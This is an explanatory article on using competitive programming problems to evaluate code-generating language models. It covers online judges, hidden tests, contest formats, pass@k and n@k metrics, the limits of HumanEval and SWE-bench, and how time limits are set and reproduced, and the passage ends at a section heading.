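# Competitive programming as a benchmark for code models: offline datasets, live judges, and time and memory limits

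## How a programming contest judges a program

Competitive programming is a sport in which contestants write short programs to solve algorithmic problems within a fixed time. Each contestant sends source code to an online judge, a server that compiles the code, runs it on inputs the contestant has not seen and returns a verdict without human marking. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) has roots going back to 1970 and held its first championship round in 1977. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school pupils, and websites such as Codeforces and the Japanese AtCoder hold rounds throughout the year.

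Researchers now use the same problems to test language models that write code. The value of such a test depends on how closely the researchers' judging matches the contest's, and contest judging involves more than comparing outputs.

### The problem "Backspace"

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) presented a DeepMind system that generates whole programs from contest problem statements. The paper's example problem was "Backspace", which Codeforces used in a round on 22 July 2021 and rates at 1500 on a difficulty scale from 800 to 3500.

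The program receives two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. Someone types s from first character to last, but may press Backspace in place of any character. Backspace deletes the last remaining character, or does nothing if there is none. The program must print YES if some choice of Backspace presses leaves exactly t, and NO otherwise. For example, typing "ababa" can produce "ba" if Backspace replaces the first and fourth characters, but it cannot produce "bb".

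The statement then limits each input to 100,000 pairs of strings, with at most 100,000 characters in any string and 200,000 in total. The setters may not use an input outside these bounds, so the contestant knows how large an input to prepare for. The program has 2 seconds and 256 MB of memory for each test. Finally, the statement gives a sample test of four pairs of strings, none longer than six characters, with its correct output.

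Pressing Backspace instead of typing a letter usually removes two characters from s, the untyped letter and the one the key deletes. A simple method therefore compares the two strings from the end. If the current letters match, it moves back one place in each string; if they differ, it moves back two places in s. The answer is YES if it matches all of t before s runs out. AlphaCode's program uses this method, and DeepMind lists it as a pass.

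It is easy to make a small mistake in this problem. One contestant, commenting below the round's announcement on Codeforces (2021), had tried both possible starting parities but overlooked that the number of characters left in s after the match must be even. A program that searches s from the front and makes this mistake gets all four sample pairs right. Given "ab" and "a", it prints YES, but the correct answer is NO because pressing Backspace instead of typing "b" also deletes the "a".

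### From submission to verdict

Under Codeforces' formal rules, posted by the site's founder (MikeMirzayanov), a contestant submits one source file of at most 64 kilobytes and chooses a compiler. If the code compiles, the judge runs the program on one test after another. The program passes a test only if it ends normally, stays within the time and memory limits and prints a correct answer. It must pass every test to solve the problem.

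The main verdicts, with the abbreviations in AtCoder's *Glossary*, are these:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accepted (AC) | The program passed every test. |
| Wrong answer (WA) | The program finished, but its output was incorrect. |
| Time limit exceeded (TLE) | The program had not finished when its time for the test ran out. |
| Memory limit exceeded (MLE) | The program tried to use more memory than the problem allows. |
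| Runtime error (RE) | The program crashed, for instance on a division by zero or a stack overflow. |
| Compile error (CE) | The compiler rejected the source code, so no test ran. |

Judges do not all classify failures the same way. The ICPC World Finals have no separate memory verdict. Kattis, another online judge, has one, but its *List of possible judgements* warns that a program that asks for too much memory may crash before the judge registers the excess, in which case the contestant sees a runtime error. A rejection also names only one fault. According to ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2024), a program that is both too slow and wrong may receive either verdict, since it may be run on several input files. These conventions affect any count of how many model programs fail on time or on memory.

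A judge may also have to accept more than one output as correct. "Backspace" accepts YES and NO in any mix of upper and lower case. ICPC problems with decimal answers state a tolerance. Many problems have more than one right answer, such as any shortest route. Each of these needs a checker (also called a special judge), a program written for that problem which decides whether an output is valid. Li and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the problems in their validation set allow several outputs.

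In an interactive problem, the submitted program exchanges messages with a judge program, which may choose its next message based on the previous answer to expose an error. If the submission does not flush its output buffer, both programs wait for each other, and the verdict is "time limit exceeded" even though the algorithm may be correct.

### Why hidden tests include the largest inputs

The sample test illustrates the format, but the verdict depends on the hidden tests. Li and colleagues reproduce one hidden test for the problem "Backspace", which contains ten pairs of random-looking strings, and note that more than a hundred more extensive tests follow it.

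Suppose a contestant solves the problem with a table that has one cell for every pair of positions in s and t. On the longest sample pair, the table has 30 cells and the program finishes at once. With two strings of 100,000 characters, the table has 10 billion cells. At one byte per cell, that takes 10 GB, about forty times the memory limit. Even a version that kept only one row at a time would have to fill five billion cells a second to meet the time limit. The method that reads from the end needs at most 100,000 steps on the same input. Both methods give correct answers and pass short tests. Setters include inputs near the maximum size because the limits have little effect without them.

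Tests need small inputs as well as large ones, because a few huge random strings might never expose the mistake that the pair "ab" and "a" catches. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a system that uses language models to write contest problems and tests, combines three kinds of input: every small case, random and extreme cases, and cases structured to make particular slow algorithms do as much work as possible. A separate program, the validator, discards any input that breaks the stated constraints, because a correct program may crash on input it isn't required to handle.

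### How the contest formats differ

At the ICPC World Finals, teams of three share one computer for five hours. Each submission is accepted or rejected, with no partial credit. The team that solves the most problems wins, and the lowest total time breaks ties. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to its acceptance, plus 20 for every earlier rejection on that problem, not counting compile errors. For example, a team that solves a problem at minute 50 on its third attempt adds 90 minutes. Rejections on a problem that the team never solves add no time.

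The IOI gives partial credit. Contestants work alone on three tasks a day for two days, and each task is worth 100 points divided among subtasks. A program's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any of that subtask's tests, so failing one test usually loses all the points for that subtask but doesn't affect the others. The contestant keeps the best result for each subtask across all submissions, so 30 points on one subtask from an early program and 40 on another from a later one make 70. Setters commonly reserve the largest inputs for the harder subtasks. In an IOI version of "Backspace", the program with the 10-billion-cell table would therefore probably earn some points, although it would earn none at the ICPC.

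Codeforces also lets contestants try to break each other's programs. During a standard round, it runs submissions only on "pretests", usually two to ten tests that typically leave out maximal inputs and corner cases, according to its founder's introduction to the format on the site. A contestant who has passed them may lock the problem, giving up the right to resubmit, and then read the programs of others in the same room. If one looks faulty, the contestant can try to hack it by submitting an input meant to make it fail. The system checks that the input obeys the constraints and runs the program on it. A successful hack earns 100 points and an unsuccessful one loses 50. After the round, the judge runs the surviving programs on the full set of tests.

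Hacks matter when pretests are weak, as contestants complained they were for "Backspace". One said that, apart from the sample, all but two of the pretests contained a single pair of strings. Another knew of only one hack that worked, "ab" with "a". Others said their programs passed during the round but failed afterwards. In some rounds, Codeforces opens hacking to a wider public after the contest. The announcement of a 2024 round for less experienced contestants (Codeforces, 2024) set aside 12 hours for this, after which the judge would rerun all accepted programs on the successful hacks. The final tests can therefore include inputs that people designed to make particular wrong programs fail.

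Points on Codeforces also fall with time and failed attempts. Under the original scheme, someone who solved a 1,000-point problem after ten minutes on the third try received 860 points. After a rated round, the site adjusts each contestant's rating, a number that summarises results over many contests.

AtCoder runs two kinds of contest. In the algorithm division, a program is either right or wrong, as in "Backspace". AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* had five problems worth between 900 and 2,500 points, and ranked contestants by points and then by a time penalty. The heuristic division sets problems whose best solution is hard to find. AtCoder's page for its third Masters Championship, *第三回マスターズ選手権*, describes the goal as creating a better solution, so contestants compete on the quality of their answers. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* had a single problem, and contestants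 could resubmit every five minutes without penalty. A model's result in the heuristic division is therefore a score and a rank, and does not measure how often its programs are fully correct on algorithm problems.

### Offline datasets, live judges and live contests

A researcher has three ways to judge a model's programs. The first is an offline dataset, a stored set of problems and tests run on local machines. CodeContests, which Li and colleagues released with AlphaCode, has 13,328 problems for training, 117 for validation and 165 for the final test. An offline dataset is cheap, repeatable and independent of any website. But Codeforces truncates the tests it displays when they are longer than about 400 characters, and a maximum-size input for "Backspace" has 200,000. Tests copied from the site therefore lack the large inputs needed to enforce the time and memory limits, and anyone building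 a dataset from them has to write substitutes.

A live judge is the contest platform's own judge, which applies the official tests, checkers and limits to submitted programs, whether the contest is still running or ended years ago. A live contest is one that the model enters while it is running, before its problems are public. Live contests normally use a live judge. The official judge makes the verdict trustworthy, but only entry during the contest ensures that the model could not have seen the problem or its published solutions beforehand.

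For AlphaCode's best-known result, Li and colleagues submitted its programs to the live Codeforces judge for ten contests held in December 2021, but not while the contests were running. They then calculated where it would have placed, using simulated time penalties. They considered entering a running contest unbiased, but too complex and unstable for a regular benchmark. AtCoder, by contrast, announced a live match between its human finalists and an OpenAI agent as part of each of its 2026 finals.

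Contest organisers also distinguish between live contests and practice. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement* (2025) bans generative AI from the site's regular algorithm contests, except for translating problem statements. The full rules (AtCoder, 2025) apply only while a contest is running and do not restrict practice on past problems.

### Counting solved problems: pass@k and n@k

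A model can write many different programs for one problem, so a solve rate is only meaningful alongside the number of attempts allowed. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs is accepted. All k programs are run on the hidden tests. A contestant could not submit this way for large k, because contests penalize rejected submissions in points or time.

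Li and colleagues therefore introduced n@k. The system generates k programs but may submit only n of them, which it must choose using information a contestant would have, such as the sample test. When n equals k, n@k is the same as pass@k.

Suppose a model has written ten programs for one problem, and two are correct. Four pass the sample test, but two of those will fail later.

- For pass@3, draw three of the ten at random and submit them all. Of the 120 possible draws, 56 contain no correct program, so the chance of solving the problem is 64/120, or 53%.
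- For 1@3, draw three, discard any that fail the sample, and submit one of the rest, picked at random. In 100 of the 120 draws at least one program survives, and the program submitted is correct half the time. The chance is 42%.
- For pass@1, draw one program and submit it. The chance is 20%.

The benchmark's score is the average of such chances over all problems. Having to choose which program to submit lowers the chance from 53% to 42%. Even with a single submission, a system that can generate spare programs and check them against a sample test raises its chance from 20% to 42%.

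AlphaCode relied on this second gain. It generated up to a million programs per problem, used the sample tests to discard about 99% of them, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. With ten submissions drawn from a million samples (10@1,000,000), its 41-billion-parameter model solved 34.2% of the validation problems. Codeforces allows more than ten submissions per problem, and Li and colleagues also tested the system there without the limit of ten. Its average placing improved from the top 54.3% to the top 48.8%, while submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8.

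## Why use contest problems instead of short functions

Most of the tasks researchers first used to test language models on code were far smaller than contest problems. The best-known collections, HumanEval and MBPP, consist of short Python functions. Much of the case for contest problems is that they test what these two collections leave out.

### HumanEval and MBPP

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that OpenAI created to test Codex, a language model it had trained further on public code. The model receives a function's name and arguments with a short description, and must write the body. One task, adding up the odd elements in even positions of a list, takes a single line, and Codex got it right in 17% of attempts. On a harder task, decoding a string whose letters another function had rotated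 in groups of three, it succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of the set and GPT-3 solved none. The researchers wrote the tasks by hand because the training data, collected from the code-hosting site GitHub, already contained solutions to many published problems.

MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, came from Google a month later. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers for 974 tasks that a beginner could solve. A typical description is one sentence long, and the median solution has five lines. Each task has three tests, which the model sees in its prompt. Some descriptions were vague, such as a request to count "the number of squares in a rectangle". On 100 tasks that also appear in a hand-corrected version of the set, the solve rate was 63% with the original wording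 and 79% with the corrected wording.

HumanEval has few tests too. Li and colleagues counted 7.77 per problem, and judged about 30% of a small sample of passing programs to be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds more tests. It prompts ChatGPT with a reference solution to generate difficult inputs, then produces many variants of them, such as by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. A program fails if its output differs from the reference solution's. The extended set, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, up from 9.6 by the EvalPlus researchers' count.

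GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on the new tests. Some rankings also changed. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored below ChatGPT on the original tests (71.3% to 73.2%) but above it on the new ones (67.1% to 63.4%). One ChatGPT program was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order, but it converted the sorted result to a set, which does not keep the order. It still passed the original tests. Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions. One of them, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets.

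Extra tests catch more wrong programs, but the tasks remain easy. By 2024 the leading models scored just above 90% on the original HumanEval. OpenAI's *simple-evals* lists GPT-4o at 90.2% to 91.0%, depending on the version, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, at 92.4%, a difference of at most four problems. In simulated Codeforces contests, however, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a rating of 808 for GPT-4o and 1258 for o1-preview, the 11th and 62nd percentiles of human contestants. On the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one contestant beats the other, a 450-point lead corresponds to winning about 93% of the time. o3, a later reasoning model that would be expected to do better, scored 88.4% on HumanEval at its high setting, below both.

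Developers of frontier models no longer report HumanEval or MBPP scores, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). HumanEval+ is still useful for other questions. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to study how the wording of a prompt affects the generated code.

### Choosing an algorithm

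Li and colleagues observed that writing a short function mostly means translating a description into code. For example, an instruction to add up the odd elements in even positions already contains the algorithm. The statement of the contest problem "Backspace", however, only describes someone typing, and the contestant has to come up with the idea of working from the end.

Austin and colleagues suspected that models had done badly on contest problems because the style of the statements obscures the algorithm. They designed MBPP's literal descriptions to shift the focus towards understanding and generating code. If they were right, a low contest score might reflect trouble with puzzles more than with programming.

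In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two abilities separately using editorials, the prose explanations of the intended algorithm that organisers usually publish after a contest. Their 83 problems came from four ICPC contests in Asia and three midterm contests of a programming course at the National University of Singapore. Each problem had its full official tests and an editorial written by a setter or tester. The researchers say the major contest sites do not host these contests, which makes it less likely that models had already seen the problems.

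Nineteen models each wrote one C++ program per problem under three conditions. In the first, the model received only the problem. In the second, it wrote its own editorial and then used that to write the program. In the third, it received the expert's editorial. The table shows the share of problems that six of the models solved and the average for all nineteen.

| Model | Problem only | Own editorial | Expert editorial |
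|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

Expert editorials helped a great deal, so part of the difficulty lay in finding the algorithm. The gain depended on the model. GPT-5 failed 27 problems on its own and 14 with the editorials, while GPT-4o went only from 77 failures to 72. Having models write their own plans first made no difference on average, probably because a model that cannot find the algorithm writes a faulty plan and then follows it.

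Models with similar contest scores can therefore have different weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-8B solved 14 and 13 problems unaided, but 40 and 20 with the expert editorials. Claude Sonnet 4 could implement many algorithms that it had failed to find, while Qwen3-8B was often unable to use the explanation.

Implementation probably explains fewer of the failures that remain under the third condition than Hadhoud and colleagues suggest. The experts wrote for readers who know the standard techniques, and one editorial left the fastest solution as an exercise. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with its own explanations. Some failures had little to do with programming skill. In 91 of the 4,731 runs, the judge recorded a compile error for a response that contained no C++ program, for instance because the model declined to try or answered in Python. The models also had one attempt and could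 not run their code, whereas contestants can test theirs before submitting.

The study also offers some evidence on Austin and colleagues' suspicion. An olympiad medallist reviewed 22 editorials that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had written for one of the course contests. Only one editorial got a crucial detail of the problem wrong or left it out. Seven proposed an algorithm that was incorrect or too slow, and none of the programs based on them passed. Of the 15 with a sound algorithm, 12 led to an accepted program. The sample is small and only one person judged it, but it suggests that these two models usually understood the problem statement and that, when they failed, it was usually at a later stage.

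### Speed, automatic checking, human difficulty and new problems

Contest problems also make efficiency part of correctness. Most HumanEval problems have no time limit, as Li and colleagues noted, so such a benchmark could accept the ten-billion-cell table for "Backspace". In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) tested six models on complete programs in five languages and found that brute-force methods that do not scale were a common cause of failure. One of the DeepSeek-R1 editorials that Hadhoud and colleagues examined had the right idea for a geometry problem but checked every cell of a grid, although only the cells on a shape's border mattered. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, that means checking a million cells instead of a few thousand.

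However, a time limit also tests the programming language and the machine. Hadhoud and colleagues found that nearly all models did worse in Python than in C++, and explained that Python programs often run out of time even when the algorithm is right. A model that answers in Python may therefore lose points because of the language.

Contest problems and HumanEval's short functions can both be checked automatically, which is an advantage over tasks that need a human reviewer. Chen and colleagues argued for running programs instead of comparing their text with a reference solution, because correct solutions can look very different from one another. They found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

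However, an automatic judge doesn't assess whether another programmer could read or extend the code. When Nogueira and colleagues measured code quality separately, correctness fell sharply on harder problems, but the gap in quality between the models' code and human code showed no such trend. A model's solve rate is thus a poor guide to the quality of its code. The reliability of the judge's verdict on correctness also depends on the quality of its tests.

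Contest problems come with a measure of difficulty based on human results, which HumanEval lacks. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that submits model programs to Codeforces, explains the site's problem ratings with the example of "Backspace", a problem that a contestant rated 1500 has an even chance of solving at first sight. Difficulty for humans also seems to roughly predict difficulty for models. Hadhoud and colleagues divided each contest's problems into thirds by how many human teams had solved them, and the models' average success rate fell from 41.3% on the easiest third to 8.0% on the hardest.

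That order has exceptions, because what is hard for people is not always hard for a model. Quan and colleagues found that models were relatively good at mathematics and at problems that mainly require careful coding. They were weak at problems about trees and at dynamic programming, which builds an answer from stored answers to smaller cases. Two problems with the same rating can therefore differ in difficulty for a model.

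The scale is also of little use when every model fails or every model succeeds. Quan and colleagues tested more than 30 models, and most struggled with even the easiest problems, so the researchers left out the hardest division. Since then, however, AI systems have beaten the best human contestants in live contests.

Finally, contests keep producing new problems. Quan and colleagues gathered 398 from 54 Codeforces contests held within six months, more than twice as many as HumanEval, whose problem set has not changed since 2021. An evaluator can therefore choose problems that appeared after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

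A problem is no longer new once its solution is public, and later models may train on that solution. Replacing old problems with new ones makes scores harder to compare over time, since a model may do better one month because that month's problems were easier. A new problem may also call for a familiar technique. Li and colleagues pointed out that human contestants, too, draw on solutions to earlier contests.

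### Contest skill and software engineering

The main objection to contest problems is that they differ from the work software developers do. A contest statement contains everything the programmer needs, and the program has served its purpose once the judge accepts it. Developers usually change a large codebase that other people wrote. The request may be vague, the change must not break anything else, and someone will have to maintain the result.

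In *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?*, Reiter (2025) makes a related criticism, comparing most coding benchmarks to the puzzles on LeetCode, a website for practising interview questions. He considers SWE-bench the best coding benchmark he knows, but argues that even a good benchmark measures something very different from what a study of practical usefulness would measure.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code from before the developers addressed the report, and must change the code to resolve it. Hidden tests then check that the change works and that the rest of the project still works. The model has to find the relevant code in a large project, which no contest problem requires.

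Nogueira and colleagues argue that complete programs are more realistic than isolated snippets because the model must handle the input, the constraints and the structure of the program together. Several of the errors they found, such as missing imports, numbers too large for their type and reads beyond the end of an array, would also cause trouble in ordinary software. But they do not claim that their results carry over to all real-world programming, and Hadhoud and colleagues also restrict their conclusions to competitive programming. The experiment by Hadhoud and colleagues suggests that performance with an expert's editorial may be more relevant to developers' work than performance without one, since developers often know what method to use and need a correct implementation. However, Hadhoud and colleagues did not test whether this is true.

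If contest skill did transfer, contest scores should predict scores on tasks like those in SWE-bench. There is little evidence that they do, because Hadhoud and colleagues tested their 19 models only on contest problems, and developers choose which other scores to publish. Indian models, for instance, have strong reported results on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench (which consists largely of contest problems), but the *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment* found no results for any of them on the four software engineering benchmarks it covered.

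The available numbers suggest that the two rankings may differ. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 solved 21.7% of Hadhoud and colleagues' problems, far behind OpenAI's o3 with 51.8% and GPT-5 with 67.5%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, the *Comparative Assessment* lists Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 first with 79.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 73.0% and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max with 67.7%. But these are different generations of models, so the change in order may only reflect Anthropic's progress in between. A proper test would give the same models both kinds of task under the same conditions.

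Such a test would also need reliable repository tasks, which have proved hard to make. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers select 500 sound tasks from SWE-bench to form SWE-benchVerified, on which the best score reached 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found material flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests imported a function by a name that the task never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name failed. HumanEval's thin tests had the opposite fault of accepting wrong programs. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some tasks or their original solutions from memory.

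OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

Even repository tasks may be more precise than real requests. *Introducing FrontierCode*, in which Cognition presents its own benchmark, argues that existing benchmarks give models too much guidance. FrontierCode's tasks leave the model to infer what the project's maintainers want. That is closer to a developer's job, but it makes automatic checking harder because a less specific request has more acceptable solutions, and the tests must recognise all of them. Contest setters avoid most of this difficulty by stating exactly what counts as a correct output.

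## What time limits test and how to reproduce them

How much work a program can do within a time limit depends on the machine, the compiler and the programming language. An evaluator who copies only the limit from the problem statement may therefore be setting a different test from the original.

### How an input bound and a limit exclude an algorithm

An inversion is a pair of numbers in a list where the larger one comes first. The list 3, 1, 4, 2 has three inversions: 3 before 1, 3 before 2 and 4 before 2. Suppose a problem asks for the number of inversions in a list of up to 200,000 numbers, with a time limit of 2 seconds.

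The obvious program compares every pair. A list of n numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is almost 20 billion when n is 200,000. Compiled code can run roughly a billion simple steps per second, so this takes about 20 seconds.

A faster program counts inversions while it sorts the list by merge sort. It splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their two front numbers. Whenever it takes a number from the right half, all the numbers remaining in the left half are larger and came earlier in the list, so it adds their count to the total. In the example, the program sorts the halves into 1, 3 and 2, 4 and finds one inversion inside each. During the merge, it takes the 2 while the 3 is still in the left half, which adds a third inversion. A list of 200,000 numbers needs about 17.6 rounds of halving, and each round handles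 every number once, so the total is about 3.5 million steps.

| Numbers in the list | Comparing all pairs | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 steps, 5 microseconds | 660 steps, under 1 microsecond |
| 10,000 | 50 million steps, 0.05 seconds | 130,000 steps, 0.1 milliseconds |
| 63,000 | 2 billion steps, 2 seconds | 1 million steps, 1 millisecond |
| 200,000 | 20 billion steps, 20 seconds | 3.5 million steps, 3.5 milliseconds |

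With 100 numbers, both programs finish almost instantly, so no realistic time limit could separate them. The slow program exceeds the 2-second limit only when the list has more than about 63,000 numbers, or about 89,000 on a machine twice as fast.

The limit applies to the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, so an algorithm that takes many steps can sometimes pass if each step is fast. Many processors can compare eight pairs of 32-bit numbers with one instruction. A program that uses this instruction would need about 2.5 seconds for all 20 billion pairs, close to the limit. If the setters raise the input bound to a million numbers, the same program needs about a minute, while merge sort takes 20 milliseconds. A larger bound therefore separates the two algorithms more safely than a tighter limit would.

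Large tests must also have the right structure. Insertion sort moves each number left past every larger one, so it makes one move for each pair that is out of order. It finishes a sorted list of 200,000 numbers almost immediately but needs about 20 billion moves for one in reverse order. It would therefore pass a test suite whose large lists are all nearly sorted.

### How setters choose the limit

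*Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026) advises ICPC judges to write slow programs as well as fast ones. Setters who want to exclude an inefficient method must implement it and make sure it fails even when cleverly coded. The guidelines warn that such programs can be surprisingly good. The technical team then runs all the judges' programs in the contest environment and reports the times of the slowest program that should pass and the fastest that should fail, each on its slowest test. The judges set the limit between those two times.

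Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a specification for the files that make up a contest problem, turns this into a calculation. Let a be the running time of the slowest example program that should pass, and e the running time of the fastest one that should be too slow. By default, Kattis sets the limit t to the smallest whole number of seconds that satisfies both of these conditions:

- t is at least 2 × a.
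- 1.5 × t is at most e.

Suppose that, for the inversion problem, merge sort takes 0.02 seconds in C++ and 1.3 seconds in Python, and the program that compares all pairs takes 20 seconds in C++. The first condition requires a limit of at least 2.6 seconds, twice the Python time, so the limit is 3 seconds. The second condition is met because 1.5 times the limit is 4.5 seconds, which is less than 20.

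Now another judge adds the version that compares eight pairs at a time and takes 2.5 seconds. The Python solution still requires a limit of at least 2.6 seconds, but the new program requires one of at most 1.67 seconds. No limit satisfies both, and Kattis treats this as an error. The setters can raise the input bound, or they can drop the Python solution and set a limit of 1 second, but then a contestant who writes the intended algorithm in Python will probably fail.

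The margins are a matter of convention. An older version of Kattis' *Problem Package Format* multiplied the slowest solution's time by 5 instead of 2, which would give about 6.5 seconds in the first example. Kattis' *Changelog* (2025) records the change to the multipliers and a new option to state a limit directly. Kattis recommends using multipliers instead of that option where possible, because they are more future-proof. When the judging machines change, the system can time the example programs again and calculate a new limit. IOI's *Contest Rules* describe its limits as generous and give twice the expected solution's time as an example.

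Setters choose a limit for each problem, so limits vary widely even within one contest. ICPC Latin America's *Time Limits for the Contest Session* (2024) lists limits of half a second per test for nine of the twelve problems, and 1, 1.5 and 5.5 seconds for the other three. One problem set on Codeforces has limits from 1 to 25 seconds.

Contests also differ in how they treat slower languages. Verhoeff and colleagues ask for reference solutions in at least two of three language families (C and C++, Java and Kotlin, and Python 3) but do not promise that every problem is solvable in every language. The Swiss Olympiad in Informatics (SOI) doubles the time and memory limits for Java and guarantees that contestants can earn full marks in Java on every task in its finals, but warns that a good solution may fail if it reads input with Java's slow Scanner class. A UC Riverside course that sets exercises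 on Codeforces also extends the limit for some languages but does not guarantee that Python will pass the largest test. If a dataset records a limit of "2 seconds" but omits the language rule, a program tested under that limit can get a different verdict than it would in the contest.

### What the judge times

A judge can measure processor time, which is how long the processor spends executing the program, or wall-clock time, which is how long the program takes from start to finish. The two can differ greatly on a busy machine. If an evaluator runs 64 programs at once on a machine with 16 processor cores, and each program needs one second of processor time, each will take about four seconds of wall-clock time. All 64 would then fail a 2-second limit on wall-clock time but pass the same limit on processor time.

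A limit on processor time alone won't stop a program that waits forever, because waiting uses almost none. The judge at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) enforces both a "virtual" limit and a real one. NERC's *Contest Rules*, which govern ICPC's regional contest for Northern Eurasia, have a separate verdict, "idleness limit exceeded", for a program that uses no processor time for a long period. This distinguishes an interactive program that has not flushed its output from one that is too slow.

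Programs that use several cores raise the opposite problem, because four cores can do four seconds of processor work in one second of wall-clock time. Such programs gain an advantage if only wall-clock time is limited. The ICPC Hong Kong regional prevents this by confining each program to a single CPU (ICPC, 2024). An offline harness that leaves all cores available could therefore accept a program that the contest would reject.

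### Why the same program gets different verdicts

Contestants often notice these differences when they resubmit a program. In *About codeforces' runtime*, the Codeforces user tosivanmak (2024) reported that a program exceeded the time limit on Codeforces but took 2,155 milliseconds on AtCoder with the same test, well within the limit. The post does not identify the cause, which could have been the processor, the compiler or its settings.

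The compiler can affect running time as much as the processor. *Contest Environment*, from the European Junior Olympiad in Informatics (eJOI), gives the contest's C++ compile command, which includes -O2, an option that tells the compiler to optimise for speed. Without it, a loop-heavy program can run several times slower. The language version can have a similar effect. A commenter on a Codeforces post by YocyCraft estimated that 64-bit operations on the site ran about twice as fast under Kotlin 1.7 as under Kotlin 1.6, and suspected that the older version was a 32-bit build.

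Other programs running on the same machine can also slow a program down. MoRanAirConditioner, another Codeforces user, twice had a program exceed the time limit in the tests after a round, then resubmitted the same code later and passed. The user blamed the number of programs the site must judge at once, which is plausible but only a guess, since running times also vary for other reasons. Measuring processor time would not remove this effect completely, because programs running side by side compete for memory access and may make the processor lower its clock speed.

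Start-up time matters most when the limit is short. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) timed programs by AlphaCode and by people for 22 Codeforces problems. On one of the easiest problems, AlphaCode's C++ program took 1 millisecond and its Python program 244 milliseconds, while the human programs took 0.7 and 247 milliseconds. None of the Python programs from either source averaged less than 0.2 seconds. The library that recorded memory use probably added to this, since Python normally starts faster. Still, under a half-second limit like those in Latin America, a fixed overhead of 0.2 seconds would take up 40% of the allowed time, whatever the algorithm.

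### Reproducing a limit on another machine

Evaluators can bring offline verdicts closer to the contest's in several ways, which correct different errors. Dedicated machines remove interference from other programs and make results repeatable, but they can still be faster or slower than the official judge. The junior olympiad grades on dedicated cloud machines with the same operating system and compiler version that contestants use, but still warns contestants that timings may differ from those on their own computers.

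Recalibration corrects for that difference. When Codeforces upgraded its servers, it doubled the measured running time for problems whose files nobody had updated, so a program that takes 400 milliseconds counts as taking 800. This keeps old limits usable, but it assumes that the new servers run every program twice as fast. That may not hold, because a software change can speed up one kind of operation much more than another, as the Kotlin example shows. The recorded running times also mislead anyone who compares them with local measurements without knowing about the doubling.

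Kattis' method is more precise because it re-times each problem's example programs. A researcher could do something similar with a dataset that stores accepted contest programs. If a program took 400 milliseconds on the official judge and takes 250 on the researcher's machine, a 2-second limit becomes 1.25 seconds. Using several programs per problem, in each language the benchmark allows, would reduce the influence of any one program that suits the new machine. The researcher should also include programs that the contest judge rejected as too slow, because a limit that passes all the accepted programs may be too loose.

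Repeated runs correct random variation, which matters because a program must pass every test. Suppose a program runs close to the limit and exceeds it in one run out of 50 on each large test. If the problem has 50 such tests and the runs are independent, the program passes all of them only 36% of the time. Rerunning each failed test once raises this to 98%. Lertbanjongngam and colleagues ran each program 100 times, and most of their measurements varied little. One human-written C++ program, for instance, averaged 1.446 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.004. Repetition cannot correct a bias that affects every run, such as a slower processor or a missing compiler option.

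Another option is to count the machine instructions a program executes. The count hardly changes when other programs are running, so it is much more repeatable than a time measurement. But some instructions take longer than others. Reading a large array in random order may take many times as long as reading it from start to finish, even with nearly the same number of instructions, because the processor must wait for data from memory. Counts also depend on the compiler. Since contest limits are in seconds, the evaluator would still need to calibrate the count against programs whose official verdicts are known.

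### When one fixed timeout is enough

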